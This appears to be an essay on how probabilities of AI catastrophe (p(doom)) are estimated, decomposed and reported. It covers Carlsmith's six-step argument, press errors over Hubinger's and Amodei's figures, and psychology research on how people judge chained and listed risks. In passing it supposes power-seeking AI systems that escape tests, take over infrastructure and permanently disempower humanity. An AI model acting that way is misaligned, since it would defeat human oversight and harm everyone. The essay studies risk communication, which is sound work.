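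A decomposition weakens the argument by separating what people can measure from what they can't. A randomised trial can test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. Past ransomware attacks provide a reference class, though the records are poor. Even for Possibility, where Carlsmith had to rely on his own forecast in 2021, new evidence now appears every month. A government that requires DNA screening because of such evidence can point to the step that screening blocks, and critics can dispute that step, without the public having to accept anyone's p(doom).

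Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock answer a related objection, that forecasts soon become no better than chance as they look further ahead. They think the most useful forecasters will be those who quickly update their forecasts of events a few years away, so that governments can keep making small adjustments. This is a good reply for risks that give early warnings, but it helps much less if the first serious failure leaves no chance to adjust.

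Governments also have to act on some view of the risk. Leaving AI alone makes sense only if the danger is small enough, and refusing to state a probability hides that judgement from the public. Without a reliable figure, they can still work out how high the risk would have to be to change the decision. Clancy did this for science. He found that, if there were no danger to civilisation itself, the benefits of faster science would outweigh the harm unless new dangers killed more than about 0.15% of the population each year. Both groups' forecasts were well below that, so which group he believed mattered only when he included the risk of extinction.

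The same is true of AI. Some policies are worth having at any plausible level of risk, but the case for a very costly one may depend on components that nobody can test. Splitting up the question doesn't tell us more about those components. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed eightfold on Disempowerment, and that alone would make their totals differ eightfold even if everyone knew the other five steps perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that no validated method supports the totals for extinction and permanent loss of control. Their argument is much weaker against the parts of a decomposition that can be checked against experiments and records.

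### The precedent of the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers have already had a similar dispute. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. It put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year of operation.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it considered the study's method sound and wanted regulators to use it more widely. But the group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

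Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. The accident supported the study's finding that seemingly minor events were a large part of the danger.

The accident was much less informative about the total probability of a core melt. American power reactors had then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year the chance of a core melt by that time was about 2%, which suggests the estimate was too low. But the chance would have been about 18% at a true rate of 1 in 2,000 and about 63% at 1 in 400, and a single accident can't show which of these rates is closer. Judging p(doom) estimates by whether a catastrophe had happened would be difficult for the same reason, with only one civilisation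 to observe instead of dozens of reactors.

The comparison with reactors makes AI risk models look better than they are, because engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might break down. Jackson and colleagues point out that no such list is possible for general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings. A method that found a reactor's weak points may therefore miss those of an AI system.

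How much this matters depends on what the risk model is for. Jackson and colleagues suggest that someone choosing between safeguards may only need to know which direction each one moves the risk, or to have an estimate that covers part of it. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is below a legal limit on risk needs an upper bound, because underestimating the risk could mean approving a dangerous system. Most current risk models can't provide one. They cover only a few of the many scenarios, so their totals are closer to lower bounds.

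Suppose a regulator allows AI to add $500 million a year to the damage from cyberattacks, and a model estimates the added damage for only some kinds of attack. If the model's total is reliably above $600 million, the regulator can conclude that AI has broken the limit, whatever the missing attacks would add. A total of $300 million wouldn't show that AI is within the limit, because the missing attacks might add another $300 million.

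## Do non-specialists get an accurate picture of the risk?

A regulator can ask a modeller for the assumptions behind an estimate, but most people only hear a percentage, usually in a news report quoting a researcher or executive. They have an accurate picture if they know which outcome the percentage refers to, by what date and under what conditions, roughly how large the risk is meant to be, and how uncertain the estimate is.

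Non-specialists can understand experts' risk estimates without agreeing with them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, members of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. The two groups may have understood the question equally well and still disagreed. But anyone who thinks the 62% refers to human extinction has misunderstood the experts' estimate.

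### One researcher's "10%"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him on X, writing that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a follow-up quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low but said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

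Together, the two posts give an outcome (everyone dies), a date (about 2036), a probability (over 10%) and the kind of AI responsible. They make clear that the estimate is Hubinger's own, but they don't explain how he arrived at it or how uncertain he is.

Coxon's post alone had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article correctly reported the outcome and date in Hubinger's estimate and presented the figure as his own view. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted the first post word for word. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* also explained that the figure was not an official Anthropic estimate and did not concern today's models. A short news report could therefore include nearly all the important details.

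Other reports changed the date. Amanda Shendruk, who writes the data newsletter Not-Ship, quoted Hubinger's "next decade" correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), but a few lines later restated it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. She may have been thinking of Coxon, who, according to Common Dreams, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used both "within the decade" and "within the next decade" for Hubinger's estimate.

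The error makes a large difference. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall in the first four. A 10% risk by 2030, continuing at the same rate, would reach about 23% over the decade. Hubinger's risk is probably not spread evenly, because it depends on systems that don't exist yet, which is another reason not to move his date earlier.

Some coverage also misattributed the estimate. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) quoted Hubinger accurately but introduced the odds as coming from "Anthropic researchers". In a television interview carried by TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger as saying "we think" the chance was more than 10%. Hubinger had written "we" only about the belief that AI could kill everyone, and "I personally" about the number. TMZ's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says A.I. Companies Need to Slow Down*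 (2026) credited the 10% to a former employee, apparently confusing Hubinger with Coxon. A reader who saw all three might have mistaken one person's guess for several people's, or for the company's.

In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, an article for the San Francisco site SFist, Maxwell (2026) summarised Hubinger's 10% estimate as the risk "without proper safeguards". But the estimate already allows for the possibility that somebody develops good safeguards in time. If 10% were the risk without safeguards, and there were a 50% chance that somebody would develop safeguards that removed the danger completely, the overall risk would be 5%.

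Some headlines changed "more than 10%" to 10%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), another Axios article, changed it to a "non-zero chance", which could also describe a chance of one in a billion.

The economist Tim Harford discussed the post in a newspaper column, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). He kept the wording and the date but left out the follow-up about present models, so readers could have thought that Hubinger was worried about current chatbots. He then mentioned the AIRO website, where forecasts by AI models at the time put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. (The 2050 figure was 6% at launch, but AIRO updates its forecasts.) This comparison is more informative than most. AIRO's 2050 figure should be higher than Hubinger's, because killing everybody would also count as killing a billion people and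 because it covers fourteen more years, but it is less than half as high. Different definitions therefore don't explain the disagreement, but a reader has to compare the outcomes and dates to see that.

A decomposition could have prevented some of these mistakes. Suppose Hubinger had written that he gave superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, a 50% chance that nobody would know how to control it by then, and a 35% chance that it would kill everyone in that case. These made-up numbers multiply to 10.5%. Readers would have seen that the danger came from future systems. Maxwell's missing safeguards would have been a separate step with its own probability.

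Breaking the estimate into steps would not have stopped anyone from writing 2030 or "we think". Journalists can miscopy the date on a chain of estimates as easily as the date on a single number. A chain also gives them more numbers to choose from, and a headline writer might have picked the 60%.

### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an estimate that was itself imprecise. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at an event in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave no date and did not say what would count as going badly. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a mixed outcome, so he was probably speaking loosely.

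Amodei put his p(doom) at 25%, and Axios explained the term to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity. A reader would conclude that he gave extinction a 25% chance, but he probably meant something wider. In a 2023 podcast interview, he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and he counted misuse and conflict between states as well as failures of the AI itself.

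Other journalists interpreted "really, really badly" differently. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the phrase to cover threats to societal systems, serious misuse of AI and existential risks. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the number to job losses and security risks in its headline, but in the article called it the chance of "AI dooming us all".

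Later lists dropped even the vague description. Shendruk's table gives Amodei 10–25% under p(doom), which she defines as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already listed his range under a similar definition, and summarised the estimates of AI's makers as "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5", although the top of his range is one in four. In September 2026, Axios quoted "really, really badly" correctly, but as evidence that leading figures in AI had been saying the same as Hubinger for years. OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an OECD website, calls the outcome "catastrophic harm" and adds the condition "if not properly regulated".

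Splitting the risk by outcome would have been more useful here than splitting it into a chain of steps. Amodei might have divided his 25% into 5% for extinction, 8% for a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, and 12% for other disasters on that scale. These figures are invented, but if they were his, anyone who quoted 25% as his estimate of extinction would be overstating it fivefold.

The same lists often leave out the period an estimate covers. Both 2026 Axios accounts include an estimate of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, but neither gives a time frame. Common Dreams gives it as three decades. Spread evenly over that period, his estimate is about 3% to 7% per decade, well below Hubinger's figure, although the two look almost the same in a list.

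Amodei has since moved away from single numbers. In a CNN interview reported in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he said it was more illuminating to "decompose those probabilities" into paths. He said the chance of disaster is very low on the right path and could be higher than 10% on the wrong one. He thought giving only a 10% figure makes the outcome sound like a matter of chance and hides the fact that people can choose.

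His two paths can easily be consistent with a single estimate. If there is a 60% chance that we take the right path, a 2% risk on that path and a 22% risk on the other, then

total risk = 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 22% = 10%

Someone who sees the whole calculation knows both the overall risk and how much it depends on which path we choose. But Amodei gave no numbers for the paths, so nobody can tell how low "very low" is or how likely he thinks we are to choose well. His version explains better what he wants the industry to do, but makes it harder to hold him to an estimate. He also believes that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge of AI, so an audience would need to know which path he considers right.

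### The survey of 272 experts

The survey by Saeri and colleagues was much more precise than either man had been. Its main result was at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in 18 of 24 domains, with the thresholds of harm, deadline and scenario all specified.

The Australian trade publication IDM kept those thresholds and the date but did not mention that the 18-of-24 result assumes business as usual. It reported further down that cost-effective measures would lower every risk, so a careful reader could have worked out that the earlier figures assumed no such measures.

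Scribner's article did nearly the opposite. Its chart kept the period and the business-as-usual condition but left out the threshold of harm. It shows a 21.5% chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous capabilities, in a section about how AI would kill us all. A reader could easily take that for a one-in-five chance of extinction by 2030, but a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also have counted. The threshold can change an estimate enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a smaller disaster a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and a larger one a 2% chance.

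The press also made the figures sound more certain than they were. IDM's article opens by saying that the panel "found" a very real risk of catastrophe, and notes that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Small changes in the definitions of harm could move some domains across the 10% threshold.

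Their paper does give a margin around each estimate, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This margin shows how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts. It doesn't account for the possibility that all the experts are wrong in the same direction. A newspaper that printed the margin without explaining it could make readers think the true risk almost certainly lies inside it.

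The researchers had already separated the conditions. They could also have asked for separate probabilities of a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and lasting damage to democracy. A journalist writing about extinction would then have had a more suitable number to use.

### How people judge chains

Even if scientists and journalists published the steps, readers would still have to combine them. For half a century, psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly on topics other than AI.

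In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second scenario has to be less likely, because an invasion is only one possible cause of a suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

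Students also judged a specific natural disaster to be more likely than a broader one that included it. They put the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the probability of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood at 3.1%.

A vivid chain of events could make an AI catastrophe seem more likely than a bare statement of the outcome would. For example, a story might describe a company automating its research, an AI system escaping from a test, and that system taking over a power grid. Some readers would probably think this story more likely than "AI causes a disaster by 2040", although it is one of thousands of ways for that to happen.

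Critics of Carlsmith's chain warn of the opposite error, but both errors can occur because the tasks differ. Yudkowsky objects to people putting a cautious number on every step and multiplying, whereas the forecasters in 1982 read a story and gave one number for all of it. Describing the steps without numbers therefore risks making readers too worried, while asking them to estimate every step risks making them too relaxed.

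A writer can also give the probability of each step and leave readers to combine them. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets. Most passed up a simple bet with a 50% chance of winning to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, where the chance is only 48%. They also preferred the 50% bet to one on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, where the chance is 52%. People seem to start from the probability of one draw and adjust too little.

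Carlsmith's six premises have an average probability of 64%, and their product is about 5%. Bar-Hillel's results suggest that someone who reads the six figures without the product will greatly overestimate the overall probability. A report can easily prevent this by printing the running product beside each step.

### How people judge lists of routes

Splitting a risk into routes, by contrast, can raise people's estimates of the total. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students to estimate the share of deaths due to various causes. Students who judged "unnatural causes" as a whole gave an average of 32%. Others judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 53%. For natural causes, the corresponding figures were 58% and 73%. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves,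 and a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind.

The higher totals weren't always more accurate. Splitting natural causes of death moved the students' estimates closer to the true figure of about 92%, but splitting unnatural causes moved them further from the true figure of about 8%. Similarly, listing bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control separately should usually raise people's estimates of AI risk, as splitting a branch did in the car failure experiment, but the higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

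People can even give a single vivid route more weight than the whole category that includes it. In a 1993 study, Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for flight insurance. On average, people offered more for a policy that covered only terrorism ($14.12) than for one that covered death from any cause ($12.03). A detailed newspaper story about one AI-made epidemic might therefore alarm readers more than a report of the combined risk from every route.

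However, Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a category a lower probability when its description listed unusual examples. A list of AI disasters that starts with swarms of microscopic robots could make the whole risk seem less likely than no list would.

These results concern people who make their own estimates. If the writer supplies the number for every route, Bar-Hillel's bets suggest that readers will make the opposite error and underestimate the total. Ten independent routes at 2% each give a total risk of 18%, but a reader who sees 2% ten times may remember a risk of about 2%. As with chains, the writer should give the total.

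### Words and ranges

Writers can avoid the arithmetic by using words such as "likely", but readers interpret them differently. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, found this out in 1951 after his office had reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When he asked the colleagues who had all agreed to that wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

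Climate scientists have tried to give such words fixed meanings. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 people 13 sentences from one of the reports and asked what probabilities they expressed. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up its definitions. Including the numbers in the sentences helped. A 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues in 24 countries and 17 languages found much the same.

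Words like "likely" become more ambiguous when a report combines several of them, and readers who interpret them differently would each think they had understood the report. Suppose a report calls each of six steps "likely", given the ones before. A reader who takes this to mean 60% would put the chance of all six at about 5%, while one who takes it to mean 80% would put it at 26%. With five independent routes that are each "unlikely", the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 23% if the word means 5% and 67% if it means 20%.

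An accurate picture also includes uncertainty, which experts may worry will lose them people's trust if they admit it. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, with 5,780 people in total. The experiments covered topics such as immigration and global warming, and one ran on the BBC News website. Some people saw only a number, while others also saw a range around it or a statement in words that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and most of the fall came from the statements in words.

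So an expert who says "5%, with a plausible range from 1% to 40%" should lose less trust than one who says "about 5%, but it could be higher or lower". However, those experiments mostly used measured quantities with fairly narrow ranges. Carlsmith's range is so wide that some readers might decide he knows nothing. They would be partly right, and an honest writer has to accept that loss of trust.

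Putting a range on every step makes the total look even less certain. If each of six steps could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, the product could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.8%. Readers who see only the ranges for the steps may not expect the highest total to be more than seven times the lowest.

### Experiments on messages about AI

Few experiments have tested messages about AI risk, and the best-known study measured people's concern rather than their understanding. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants were shown news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about harms it already causes, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.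 In every group, people worried much more about the immediate harms.

This is evidence against one common objection to p(doom). Shendruk argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as helping scammers. Harford suspects that it also draws attention away from nuclear war and pandemics, but the experiment didn't test that. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation. Journalists and legislators have limited time, and they may neglect other harms even if the public doesn't.

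The experiment can't show whether anyone came to believe the right probability. A headline could raise concern because people understood the risk better, or because they mistook a conditional estimate for an unconditional one.

No one seems to have published an experiment in which different readers are given the same AI-risk estimate as a single number, a series of steps or a story, then tested on what they understood. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by randomly assigning people to one of the three versions and asking them a week later for the outcome, date, conditions and total. They could also ask people to explain the estimate to somebody else, since many of the errors in September 2026 appeared only when one person restated another's words.

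A 2020 meta-analysis by Traci Freling and colleagues, covering research on other subjects, found that statistics generally persuade people more than anecdotes do. Anecdotes are more persuasive when people are emotionally involved, for instance because the threat is severe or affects their own health. If this also holds for AI risk, a story about extinction would probably persuade people more than a table of steps, because extinction is about as severe as threats get, but it might teach them less about the probability.

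### Do numbers give guesses false authority?

Some critics would prefer that experts stop giving the public probabilities of AI catastrophe. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that when a well-known expert announces one, people trust the expert's reputation because there are no data to trust. In the new preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say its main effect is to hide vague fears behind a "facade of quantification". They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Most probabilities that people encounter, such as a chance of rain or an insurer's estimate, come from a tested method, so people have learned to take probabilities seriously, and they do the same with p(doom) even though it has no such method behind it.

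Without the number, the claim would still be a guess, but it would be harder to examine. If Hubinger had written only that there was "a serious risk" of AI killing everyone, nobody could have pointed out that his estimate was far higher than those from AIRO's models. Kent's colleagues didn't know they disagreed until he asked them for odds.

A better remedy is to say where the number comes from. Scribner's article quotes Hinton as saying that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", which applies to his own estimate of 10% to 20%. Readers therefore got a rough estimate of the risk and a fair warning about the evidence behind it.

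Axios suggests that specialists and the public hear these figures differently. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but elsewhere it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The comparison misleads people about the evidence, because Boeing has decades of accident records and Hubinger has none. But people who were alarmed had correctly understood the size of the danger. If someone really thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone will die, their uncertainty about the reasons doesn't make the danger any smaller.

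Breaking a risk estimate into steps could add to its false authority. Six percentages, a formula and a total of 5.1% look like the result of engineering tests, even when every percentage is a guess. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should therefore label each step with the evidence for it, so that readers can see, for example, that one figure rests on an experiment and the next on the author's judgement.

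People can still learn things from the steps that they can't learn from a total. Harford describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether it would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate without helping them. For much the same reason, he doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. Someone who knows only that the risk is 10% doesn't know whether to worry about terrorists, careless companies or the AI systems themselves.

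### One estimate written three ways

The form of Carlsmith's 2021 estimate can greatly affect how readers understand it. As a single number, it might read: "There is about a 5% chance that AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070." This is short and gives the date, so people can repeat it fairly accurately. The most likely misreading is that 5% is the chance of extinction. Some readers may also misunderstand what the percentage refers to. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities about a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" for a 2005 study, and many in Europe thought it would rain for 30% of the day. A few people might similarly think that AI will harm 5% of humanity.

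The step-by-step version of the estimate gives the six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier premises are true. It shows where Carlsmith thinks the danger could stop. But a reader who skims it may forget the conditions and remember a 40% chance of a permanent loss of human power, when the unconditional figure is 5.4%. Bar-Hillel's results suggest that readers who aren't given the total will also overestimate it.

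The estimate could be written as frequencies, starting with "Imagine 100 futures that fit what we know in 2021." In 65 of them, people can build the systems by 2070, and in 52 of those they also have strong incentives to do so. In 21 of those, safe versions are also much harder to build. In 14 of those, the systems cause a trillion dollars of damage. In 5 of those, humanity permanently loses power, and nearly all of these are existential catastrophes. Each group is part of the one before, so readers don't have to multiply anything, and the 40% that was easy to misquote no longer appears.

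Some evidence suggests that people make fewer mistakes about combined conditions when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one, even though the second group includes the first. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made that mistake.

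But frequencies can also be more frightening than percentages. In a 2000 study, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read in a report that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing one. "Five futures in which humanity loses power" might similarly worry people more than "5%". Readers may also think that somebody simulated the 100 futures and counted the disasters, when Carlsmith relied only on his own judgement.
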